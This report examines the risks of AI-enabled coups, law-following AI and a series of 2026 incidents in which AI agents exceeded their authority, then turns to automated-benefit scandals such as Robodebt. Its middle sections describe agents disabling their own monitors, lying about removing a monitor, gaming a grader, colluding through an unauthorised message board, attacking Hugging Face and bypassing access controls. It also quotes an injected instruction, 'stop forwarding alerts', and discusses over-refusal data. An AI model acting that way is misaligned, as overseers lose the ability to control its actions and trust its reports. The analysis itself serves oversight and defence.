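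A takeover would be harder if the army, the intelligence agencies, the legislature and the press all had similarly good AI, because each could check the others' claims and look for signs of a plot. Exclusive access may also be hard to keep. The cost of training the most advanced models has been rising by about 2.5 times a year, but the computing power needed to reach any given level of performance has been falling by a factor of three each year, so a rival that cannot afford to lead can catch up in a year or two. That would be too slow if one project suddenly pulled far ahead, as Davidson thinks could happen. The institutions would also be weaker checks on one another if they shared a model.

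A would-be ruler might also lose control of the AI. A system that secretly had its own aims could help with the coup and then remove the person who ordered it. Davidson and colleagues accept this possibility and think that obvious signs of it would deter some plotters. But someone willing to stage a coup is already taking an enormous risk, and may trust a system that has always obeyed. This risk is a reason to expect fewer attempts, but it does not make an attempt less dangerous.

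The need for physical force is the biggest obstacle for now. Drones still need people to arm, repair and launch them, and no army has robots that can search a building, guard prisoners and direct traffic at a roadblock. Davidson and his co-authors cite an estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. The robots would also have to become competent. But a plotter would not need to automate the whole army, because a few units have often been enough to take a capital. Governing afterwards takes many more people, including police, tax collectors and engineers to run the power stations and data centres.

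### Have newer models changed the estimate?

The case for taking the risk more seriously in 2026 rests largely on Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. The UK's AI Security Institute found that it could carry out multi-stage cyberattacks and discover and exploit software flaws by itself. An attack on a country's communications or power supply at a critical moment might once have required a large team of skilled hackers. With a model like this, a handful of people might manage it, leaving fewer people who could refuse or leak the plan.

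Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. The group, called Project Glasswing, includes Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Repairing these flaws makes hacking harder for any plotter, including one in government. But a private company decided which institutions should have a powerful capability first, which is a mild form of exclusive access.

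Mythos is much weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. Disrupting a country's networks is far easier than ruling the country, and a blackout might turn undecided officers against the plotters. A coup by hacking also requires autonomous forces that the plotters can take over, and the United States has not yet set up its Autonomous Warfare Command. Other companies usually match a new model's abilities before long, so Anthropic's lead is unlikely to last. It is reasonable to raise the estimate for cyberattacks that support a coup and leave the estimate for fully automated coups roughly unchanged. Both estimates are qualitative, and Davidson and colleagues call the risk "alarmingly high" without giving a probability.

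### The proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues recommend rules on the use of AI, technical measures to enforce them, and arrangements that keep power in several hands. Their main proposals are:

- Developers should train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with secret loyalties or with evading security.
- No single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and armed forces should buy from several independent developers.
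- Outside auditors should examine models for hidden loyalties, with access to the training data and code.
- Security rules should bind senior executives, with different teams controlling different stages of development.
- Companies should tell legislators from all major parties what their most advanced models can do, including models they use only internally.
- Governments should avoid merging AI development into one national project unless they need to do so to reduce other risks.

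Some experimental evidence supports giving auditors such deep access. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave small models a hidden loyalty to a politician. Auditors who could only question the models missed the loyalty unless they already knew whom it served, while checks of the training data found the planted examples. A government that tests a finished product only by talking to it could therefore miss a hidden loyalty.

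Language models' ordinary refusals are so far a weak barrier to people seeking power. In *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how language models respond to requests that would shift power, models refused 23.6 per cent of requests for help with a power grab. They refused 14.5 per cent of requests that would only take power from others, and 3.1 per cent of those that would only add to the user's own. Average refusal rates ranged from 1.3 to 35.2 per cent across models. The results do not mean that most models would help with a coup, because the requests also involved targets smaller than a society, and models refused more often when a society would lose power.

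Even a high refusal rate offers limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If a model refuses 95 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is about 92 per cent. Davidson and colleagues therefore want companies to keep records of use and have people review them so that failed attempts are noticed, which works only if the plotter cannot delete the records.

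A powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. Davidson and his co-authors reply that changing some of them, such as a supplier's contract terms, would need another party's agreement. They also think that many people who seize power are opportunists who would not try without an easy opportunity. This is plausible for a company executive, but less reassuring for a president who has spent years removing checks and could threaten the supplier with regulation or prosecution.

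### AI that refuses unlawful orders

The rule that AI should follow the law has attracted the most legal research. Cullen O'Keefe and other legal scholars set out the idea in a 2025 article, *Law-Following AI*. They contrast a law-following agent, which serves its user within the law, with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that benefits its user and the chance of getting caught is low enough.

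The proposal applies to software the old principle that an agent need not obey an illegal instruction. Under American law, employees and other agents have no duty to carry out such instructions, and soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders, even from the president. People also have a personal reason to refuse, since they may go to prison if they obey. Fear of prison doesn't deter an AI agent, and the people above it may be shielded from legal consequences too. Presidents can pardon subordinates, officials have various immunities from lawsuits, and in 2024 the Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts.

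Replacing an official with AI can leave a victim with no remedy. In the article's example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner his medicine, and the prisoner loses some of his sight. He can sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights. If an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing, it is not legally a person he can sue, the state may be immune, and the medical staff acted on a note they believed to be real.

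O'Keefe and his co-authors therefore want proof that an AI agent follows the law before a government gives it a sensitive role. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that the agent should obey the law even when someone instructs it not to. Congress could also declare any official act by an uncertified agent void. The scheme would make AI agents "legal actors", with duties but no rights of their own. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines whether this status has legal precedents and whether the scheme is technically feasible.

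A certification test would need realistic requests. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) uses 96 of them, adapted from Andrew Hall's Dictatorship Eval, on subjects including military coups, election manipulation and the surveillance state. Such a test could catch a model that openly agrees to help, but it would provide little evidence about a model with a well-hidden loyalty, or about an agent that is given a coup plan split into a hundred harmless-looking tasks.

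More than 40 scholars discussed the proposal at Cambridge in August 2025. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that they disagreed about how well lawsuits would restrain private companies, but that few disputed that the threat of liability would restrain government AI less than it restrains human officials. Some participants worried about enforcing the law too strictly. Legislatures write many rules assuming officials will use discretion, and a machine that applied every rule to the letter could itself be oppressive.

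### Who decides what is lawful?

An AI system that can refuse unlawful orders can also refuse lawful ones by mistake. Suppose one order in 10,000 is unlawful, and the system refuses 99 per cent of unlawful orders and 1 per cent of lawful ones. It would block about 100 lawful orders for every unlawful one it stopped. Commanders would soon demand a way to override it, and someone plotting to seize power could use the same override.

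Limiting refusal to a short list of orders could reduce this problem. O'Keefe and his co-authors think that constitutional law and the central parts of criminal law matter much more than minor rules. An armed force could program its systems never to act against the legislature, the courts or polling stations without approval from outside the chain of command. Lawful orders of that kind are rare, so a wrongful refusal would seldom do much harm. For other doubtful orders, the system could pause and ask a military lawyer, though a ten-minute pause that is acceptable for an arrest could be fatal in air defence.

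Someone must also decide what the law means. An AI that relied on its own reading might reach odd conclusions and act on them everywhere at once. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but courts never rule on many of the limits on presidential power. A single judge's ruling might also change the behaviour of every AI system in government, so *Law-Following AI* suggests giving such cases to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country.

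The president's legal authority poses the hardest problem in the United States. Presidents can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, usually through the Department of Justice. In February 2025 President Trump ordered executive branch employees not to advance, as the position of the United States, any legal interpretation that contradicts his or the attorney general's. If government AI had to accept those interpretations, a president could make it obey by declaring his orders lawful. But if Congress allowed it to reject them, that might interfere with the president's constitutional powers. *Law-Following AI* leaves this question open, and no court has answered it.

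AI that obeys the law would protect a country better against a sudden coup than against backsliding. A leader who controls the legislature can change the law first, and the AI would enforce the new version. The same system could be a tool of repression in a dictatorship. Current models lean towards obeying rules, whatever their origin. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked models to help people get round rules that were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or deserved an exception. The models refused 75.4 per cent of the requests. In most cases they discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience, but this did not stop them from refusing. After a successful coup, such models might refuse to help citizens evade the new ruler's decrees.

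In a continuity emergency with rival claimants to the presidency, the AI might be unable to determine whose orders were lawful. It might refuse a genuine successor or obey an impostor, and whoever controlled its information could influence which claimant it obeyed. The safest system would probably keep existing services running but accept no new orders to use force inside the country until a judge or surviving legislators confirmed who was in charge. Defence against an attack from abroad would need separate authority, granted in advance, because an enemy could otherwise disable it by creating doubt about the succession.

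## Could AI systems inside the state act against their own chain of command?

AI systems can exceed their authority even when no official is plotting to seize power. In 2026 AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, opened files they had no permission to read and switched off their own monitoring. Most of these agents belonged to AI companies, though a British government institute ran some. In nearly every case with enough public detail to judge, they were trying to finish a task a person had given them. No public case involves a weapon or a classified network, and none shows an agent with a lasting aim of its own against the people it worked for. Governments still have reason to study the incidents, because armed forces are deploying models from the same companies.

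### Three causes that look alike

Suppose an air base is keeping radio silence, and the AI agent that handles its messages stops sending security alerts to headquarters. Officers at headquarters see only that the alerts have stopped.

The agent may have misread its task and applied an order about radio to alerts that travel by cable. Something very similar happened at OpenAI on 3 October. An agent running on the company's GPT-6.1 Sol model was told not to send messages on the office chat app and took this as permission to switch off alerts to the security team, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

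Misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers or operators did not intend, could produce the same silence. If training rewarded the base's agent for keeping the number of open alerts low, it may have learned that hiding alerts earns as much reward as fixing the faults behind them. Developers call this reward hacking. A clearer order might not help, because the agent could understand it and still score better by evading it.

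Or an enemy may have altered the agent by corrupting its training data or tampering with its software before delivery. Russian intelligence tampered with the American company SolarWinds' software in this way in 2020. About 18,000 customers downloaded an infected update, and the intruders got into nine federal agencies. An enemy can also plant instructions in material the agent reads. Language models receive orders and information as one stream of text, so an email containing the words "stop forwarding alerts" may work as an order.

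Each cause needs a different remedy, and an investigator would look for different signs:

| Cause | What an investigator might find | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | The behaviour stops when someone rewrites the instruction | Clearer orders and narrower permissions |
| Misalignment | It recurs in fresh copies under clear instructions, mainly when breaking the rule pays | Retrain or withdraw the model |
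| Tampering | An untouched copy behaves normally, or the trouble starts after the agent reads certain material | Isolate the system, find the intruder, restore a clean version |

If officers at the base mistake an intrusion for a badly worded order, they may rewrite the order and leave the intruder in the system. The tests can also miss a secret loyalty, since a model that has one may behave normally until it meets the situation it was built for.

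Some cases do not fit a single row. On 6 October OpenAI discovered that an agent running on GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, had removed a monitor from a program it was moving. The reference code it was copying had no monitor, so this could have been a misreading. But the agent then told its user it had not removed the monitor, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for either October case.

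American agencies have sensibly defined AI "control incidents" without reference to motive. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*, three agencies, including the National Security Agency, published voluntary practices on 16 October for handling these incidents, in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's controls. An operator can therefore declare an incident and stop the agents before anyone knows why they acted.

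### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A researcher from another group, Redwood Research, took part in METR's investigation.

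OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. By mistake, an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to fool the automated grader.

OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages on a shared server. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grader worked. They already had a method of producing the answers, but thought the grader would check how they had got them. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so the attack was pointless even by the agents' own standard.

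Misreading does not explain this, because the agents' written reasoning often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." (Such text is useful evidence, though it may not reflect everything that drives a model's behaviour.)

The agents also formed a chain of command that no person had authorised. One agent issued roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the message board, and others passed work further down. They developed rules for holding, vetoing and stopping one another's projects. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and went ahead. For armed forces this may be the most worrying detail in either account, because the agent correctly identified the limit of its authority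 and then accepted permission to exceed it from an agent with no more authority. An enemy who could post to such a board could give the same go-ahead.

Some agents refused to take part after seeing what the others were doing, and one vetoed another agent's proposal to email a real researcher because it considered the email a form of deception. But no agent alerted a person. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six in which an agent considered doing so.

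Supervision failed in several ways, most of them avoidable. OpenAI left off many of the safeguards it applies to public products and did not run the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. It believes those monitors, in their current form, would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. One team noticed the messages in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not realize how significant they were. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, nine days after the agents broke in.

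The early July incident shows why switching agents off may not be enough. OpenAI rebuilt the affected server, which happened to erase the first message board, and restarted its tests. New agents had set up another board by 8 July. They had no memory of the first one, so the behaviour probably came from the model's training. OpenAI found that rates of complex cheating and unauthorised communication had risen during a training run that contributed to the model. A commander who shuts down a misbehaving agent and starts a fresh copy could see the same misbehaviour again.

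METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for much of the analysis. They could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified. The agents were testing the technique on a small scale, and their stated purpose was to deceive the grader, but a military inquiry that relied on such records would have to check them against logs the agents could not alter.

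### Other agents that exceeded their authority

In June an OpenAI research agent got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, according to Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?*. Hall's *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* describes the material as health care records and says the agent obtained it secretly during an internal test. A statistics portal would normally hold totals, but it is unclear whether the agent saw anything about individual patients.

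On 15 October, OpenAI gave details of four June incidents, one of which may be the same case. A model looking up past numbers of hospital beds on a government statistics site was refused access and bypassed the permission check. In another incident, a model trying to answer five ordinary questions downloaded 147,451 rows of private data from a research organisation. It did not disclose this, and it still answered all five questions wrongly, according to Centrum.cz's *AI od OpenAI získala 147 tisíc řádků neveřejných dat a obešla zabezpečení*. Nobody had asked either model to attack anything. The incidents are evidence that an agent given a harmless task may still use harmful methods, and may treat access controls as obstacles to get around.

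American agencies have had similar incidents. During testing, OpenAI's agents targeted websites of the Commerce Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Education, according to *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (Moon, 2026). The agents obtained some data, CBS News reported in *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*. Tribune Online also lists break-ins by Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and a false tip about a murder that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police.

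On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people download and trust. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports rates of 29.2 per cent of runs for Astra and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had switched off OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks, so the figures do not describe the public product, but they suggest that greater capability did not make the model more likely to stay within limits.

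Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in other independent tests, Astra asked for permission and sometimes carried on without receiving it. An approval requirement doesn't constrain an agent that can decide whether to wait for an answer. Any system that is supposed to have a human in the loop therefore needs a separate mechanism that blocks the action until approval arrives.

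AISI also had a real incident on 28 July, when it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of the 10. The agents were working for a government body whose staff specialise in AI risk, so other public agencies should not assume they would control agents better.

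Later in September OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision shows that testing can reveal before release that a model exceeds its instructions, and that a company will sometimes delay a valuable product for this reason. It does not show what the model was trying to do. Shelving a release also does not remove the risk inside a company. The agent that silenced OpenAI's security alerts on 3 October ran on another model in the GPT-6.1 series.

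### Were the agents hostile?

Sceptics have a good case that these incidents provide little evidence about whether AI systems would rebel. The software developer Simon Willison found AISI's July result "entirely unsurprising", because AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally stop cyberattacks. AISI itself called for caution in interpreting the result. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the July attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously.

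The details of the Hugging Face attack mostly support this reading. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to gain information for the others, which is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive. When Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out, one assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people, though it warned its searches could have missed stronger signs.

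An earlier AISI study tested directly for sabotage. It placed four advanced models in a simulated AI laboratory as coding assistants on safety research and found no confirmed case of it, according to the website Nexairi Mentis. Some of the models often refused the work, but they did so openly, so a supervisor could notice. The models could not reliably tell the scenarios from real use, which makes the result more credible. But the study included Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which are older than the models in the summer's incidents.

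The sceptics' case gives governments less reason to relax. The test conditions they point to, with filters off and a task that involves hacking, are close to what a military cyber unit would want. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reported, based on internal documents, that the US military is trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack its adversaries. OpenAI found that the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT product could reduce its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A cyber unit would have to replace many of those restrictions with its own, and nobody outside the unit knows how well they would work.

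An agent can also do serious damage without a hostile aim. A cyber agent ordered to disable one radar might break into a neighbouring network to get a password, and that network might belong to the enemy's nuclear warning system. The enemy would see the intrusion but could not tell that its only purpose was to disable the radar.

### What a security setting changes

An AI agent that exceeds its authority inside a company can usually reach other companies' servers, but inside a defence ministry it might reach targeting data, ship movements or drone controls. Classified networks also connect many sensitive systems to one another, on the assumption that everyone inside has passed a background check.

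Outsiders would find a classified incident much harder to investigate. METR received more than a thousand full transcripts from OpenAI and published its findings within seven weeks of the attack. A classified incident might never reach similarly skilled people outside the agency concerned. Even civilian companies disclosed many of the 2026 cases weeks or months late, and some became public only because independent researchers found them, according to Ekonomist's *ABD'de bankalar ve enerji şirketlerine "yapay zeka saldırısını bildir" çağrısı*.

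Switching off an AI system is more dangerous in a war. OpenAI's staff must now pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule suits a research laboratory, but a frigate under missile attack does not have 30 minutes, and the ship might be sunk if its crew shut down the software that coordinates its defences. Its captain would have good reason to keep a suspect system running, and even more reason if the crew no longer practised working without it.

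Hostile intelligence services would spend years trying to get into an AI system that helps choose targets, though they have little interest in making a shopping assistant misbehave. They could try to control the system or just destroy confidence in it. If a unit shut down its AI at every alarm, an attacker could set off false alarms just before an assault.

### What protects military systems

Unlike most companies, armed forces can also run an agent on a network isolated from the internet, where it cannot attack outside websites and an enemy cannot easily send it instructions. But isolation is never perfect. In 2008 a flash drive carried malicious software onto classified American military networks. OpenAI's agents escaped a restricted network through a service for installing software packages, which the designers had left connected. Even when isolation holds, it does not stop an agent from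 misbehaving inside the network.

Security clearances reduce the number of people who could tamper with a model. They are little use for vetting the model itself, because it has no financial records or acquaintances to check. But testers can give a model the same opportunity to misbehave a thousand times, which they could never do with an officer. Agencies can also limit AI agents to the information their work requires, as they do with cleared staff. An agent that orders spare parts doesn't need access to war plans, and denying it access prevents it from leaking or misusing them.

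Hardware interlocks are the strongest protection against an unauthorised act. American nuclear bombs carry permissive action links, locks that prevent a bomb from being armed without the right code. An AI agent that had taken over every planning computer would still lack that code. Relying on software instead is dangerous. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, lacked the mechanical interlocks of earlier models, and its faulty software gave six patients massive overdoses. But interlocks do not help if false information persuades the people who hold the codes to use them.

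Testing AI with military discipline may matter as much as any device. Armed forces already inspect nuclear units with little notice and halt flying after a crash until they understand the cause. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a similar practice for AI, the stand-down drill, in which testers order agents to stop, then check that they have lost access to their tools and are doing nothing. The drill has to include teams of agents, because tests of single agents could have missed what happened on OpenAI's message board. Commanders need time for such tests, and Hegseth's push for speed may not leave them enough.

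### From a local failure to a catastrophe

Loss of control is a state of affairs in which people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off an AI system in time to prevent serious harm. For this to become a catastrophe inside a state, several conditions would have to hold together. The evidence for them is uneven:

| Condition | Public evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An agent acts outside its authority | Strong, with cases from several developers |
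| It does so in ordinary work, outside special tests | Some, from OpenAI's two October cases; the rate is unknown |
| It can get past the barriers around it | Strong for company networks, none for classified ones |
| It can reach weapons, or people who will use them on its word | Partial; AI informs targeting, but no known agent of this kind controls major weapons |
| People do not stop it in time | Some; OpenAI took days to notice its agents, but could then stop them |
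| The harm spreads too far to repair | None from an AI agent |

The table omits a lasting hostile aim because only some routes to catastrophe need one. If an agent misreads an order and disables an enemy's warning radar during a crisis, the damage may be complete in minutes, whatever the agent does next. An agent trying to keep power from its operators would need a consistent aim across many copies and many weeks, and a way to keep running after people tried to stop it. The Hugging Face agents did hand unfinished work to successors, but they ran on OpenAI's computers, and the aim they passed on was to beat a test.

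The conditions are also linked, because a more capable model is better at getting past barriers and avoiding notice, and officials are more likely to give it important work. Treating the conditions as independent would therefore understate the danger.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as a situation with no clear path to regaining control. It judged in February that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. It also reported that experts disagreed widely about how likely such an outcome is. The July attack is a reason to raise the estimate of how well AI systems can work autonomously, since hundreds of agents sustained a complicated operation for days without human direction. It does not overturn the report's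 main judgement, because people regained control once they understood what was happening.

METR did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and The Decoder reports that METR wants future inquiries to do so. A defence ministry could test this without waiting for an incident. It could build a copy of a command network with simulated weapons and give a team of agents a task they can complete only by unauthorised means. The testers could then post an order to proceed from a fake officer, and record how many agents obeyed it, how many refused and how many reported it to a real officer.

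## What happens when a government runs on automated decisions it cannot check?

A government system can harm hundreds of thousands of people while working exactly as designed. Agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands used automated systems to identify people who had supposedly received benefits they were not owed, and courts and official inquiries later examined all three cases in detail. Only the Dutch system used a model that learned from data, so the cases are indirect evidence about AI. They are better evidence about what officials do when a machine makes decisions faster than anyone can check them.

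### Robodebt

Between 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government demanded money from about 433,000 people using a calculation it had no legal power to rely on. Under the scheme, known as Robodebt, the government claimed at least A$1.763 billion and recovered about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

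Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not AI. Software took the income an employer had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, divided it evenly among the fortnights in that period, and compared the result with what the person had declared when claiming benefits. The royal commission that investigated the scheme called the automation "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

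Dividing income evenly is accurate only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the second half. Averaging the earnings over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight for the whole year. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (the real rules were more complicated).

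| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings the system assumed | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit the system thought was due | Not claimed | A$50 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$450 |

The system would bill a person A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the scheme's 10 per cent penalty, even though they had declared every dollar correctly and owed nothing. The errors don't cancel out over the year, because the system overstates the person's income in the half when they claimed benefits and understates it only in the half when they claimed nothing. The social policy professor Peter Whiteford wrote in The Conversation that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

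Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that the law required officials to use a person's actual fortnightly income. According to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention income averaging and falsely said that the way officials assessed income would not change. By January 2017 the media were full of stories about wrong debts, including one about a young man's suicide. Ministers responded by attacking the people who complained.

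Members of the appeals tribunal ruled in a number of cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but ignored the reasoning, which was easier to do because the tribunal did not publish the decisions. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent draft advice that averaging was unlawful, but officials did not have it finalised or act on it.

Two Federal Court lawsuits ended the scheme. In the first, the department recalculated the woman's debt as zero, hoping to avoid a ruling. In the second, the government accepted a declaration that averaged income could not establish a debt. The minister announced the change in November 2019, nearly five years after the first legal warning and nearly three years after the government should, in the commission's view, have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme.

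The budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The New Daily (2026) puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. In June 2026 a court approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, and some claimants may wait until July 2028 for their money.

### MiDAS in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to process unemployment claims and detect fraud. Like Robodebt, it spread people's income over time in a way that produced many false matches, according to a summary of a federal ruling in the legal database Midpage (2019). MiDAS then sent each flagged person a multiple-choice questionnaire that did not explain why they were suspected. Not returning it, or choosing certain answers, led to a finding of fraud, according to a summary of the Sixth Circuit's *Patti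 Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a later ruling in the same dispute. Until August 2015, no person reviewed these automatic findings, which carried a penalty of four times the disputed amount.

Michigan's automated system flagged 53,633 cases of unemployment benefits fraud in less than two years. The state first reviewed some of these cases and found that 93 per cent of those it reviewed were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Estimates of the number of people wrongly accused range from just over 20,000, in Michigan Public's *State falsely penalizes thousands for unemployment benefits fraud* (2017), to 40,000, in Bridge Michigan. The lower figure probably counts only the cases in that first review.

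The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes what happened to Grant Bauserman. In December 2014 the agency told him he owed US$19,910. He protested through its website, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it looked at the information he had sent, declared its own decision "null and void" and returned the money.

Michigan stopped making fraud findings without human review in August 2015, a few months after claimants sued in federal court. For years the agency fought Bauserman's lawsuit for compensation, until the state's highest court ruled in 2022 that people could sue the state for damages over such violations of their rights. In January 2024 a court approved a US$20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally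 Settled*). The political news service Gongwer wrote during the litigation that the state had never really said whether the software had malfunctioned or had worked as designed with bad settings.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare and can reclaim it later. From 2013, a self-learning model gave applications a risk score, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that the model treated foreign nationality as a risk factor and that officials received no explanation for high scores. The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

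Officials used the model to help choose whom to investigate, but the worst financial harm came from a rule written by people. If parents couldn't prove that they had paid their own share of the childcare costs, the tax authority could reclaim the whole year's allowance, even when the amount in question was only a few hundred euros. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. Early estimates put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000.

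In March 2017 a lawyer at the tax authority advised that it had acted unlawfully in a large group of cases and should compensate the parents. Her managers set the advice aside. The national ombudsman published a critical report that August, but the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and a few members of parliament kept pressing for documents. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed parliament and the judges as well as ministers and officials. The government resigned in January 2021.

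### Why the errors spread and lasted

An official who misunderstands a rule harms only the people whose files he handles, and other officials may still apply it correctly. A mistake in central software is a common-cause failure that affects everyone the software assesses. Before Robodebt, Australian officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, but in late 2016 the new system was sending out 20,000 notices a week.

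The larger scale also meant weaker grounds for suspicion in each case. Robodebt began with 866,857 mismatches from three tax years, or about 289,000 a year, roughly 14 times as many as officers used to examine. Officers had already dealt with the most likely cases in those years, so the remaining files probably contained fewer large overpayments.

All three governments made citizens prove their innocence. The Australian department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, but Robodebt asked about earnings from up to five years before. Only about 40 per cent of people had made contact in the 2015 trials, so officials could have expected most of the rest to receive an averaged debt without giving their side. Michigan went further and treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud, which is weak evidence because the letter may have gone to an old address. Michigan Public (2016)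 reported that the state auditor found many people had never received notice and only 8 per cent of the fraud findings survived an appeal.

Automation also removed the staff most likely to notice the mistakes. Before Robodebt, an Australian compliance officer would have read the file, contacted the person and asked the employer for exact dates. Any of these steps could have shown that someone had worked for only half the year. Robodebt's savings depended on skipping them, and officials deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters. When the online system failed, the department had to bring in many temporary workers to answer enquiries. Michigan reportedly cut about a third of its unemployment agency's staff around the time it introduced MiDAS. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the royal commission's finding that "removing the human element"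 was a key factor in the harm.

Officials had reasons to defend the systems even after they learned of the errors. Each false debt that someone paid looked like a saving in the accounts, so Robodebt's errors could make it appear more successful. Admitting the mistake would have meant repaying the money and explaining why earlier assurances were false.

AI could make such errors harder to find. Robodebt's rule was simple enough that anyone could understand it and see what was wrong. Whiteford warned about income averaging in 2017 and recalled thinking "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter. But a machine-learning model may weigh hundreds of factors differently for each person. A lawyer might win one client's case against it without finding an unlawful rule that would settle the other 400,000 cases.

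AI could also prevent some of these errors. A language model could read a bundle of payslips and detect that they stopped in December, which Robodebt's software was not built to do. Agencies that cannot afford an experienced officer for every file might use AI to give people more individual attention than before, depending on the goal they give the model. A model rewarded for the amount of debt it finds could repeat Robodebt's mistakes and write more persuasive letters to the people affected.

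### AI in administration since 2025

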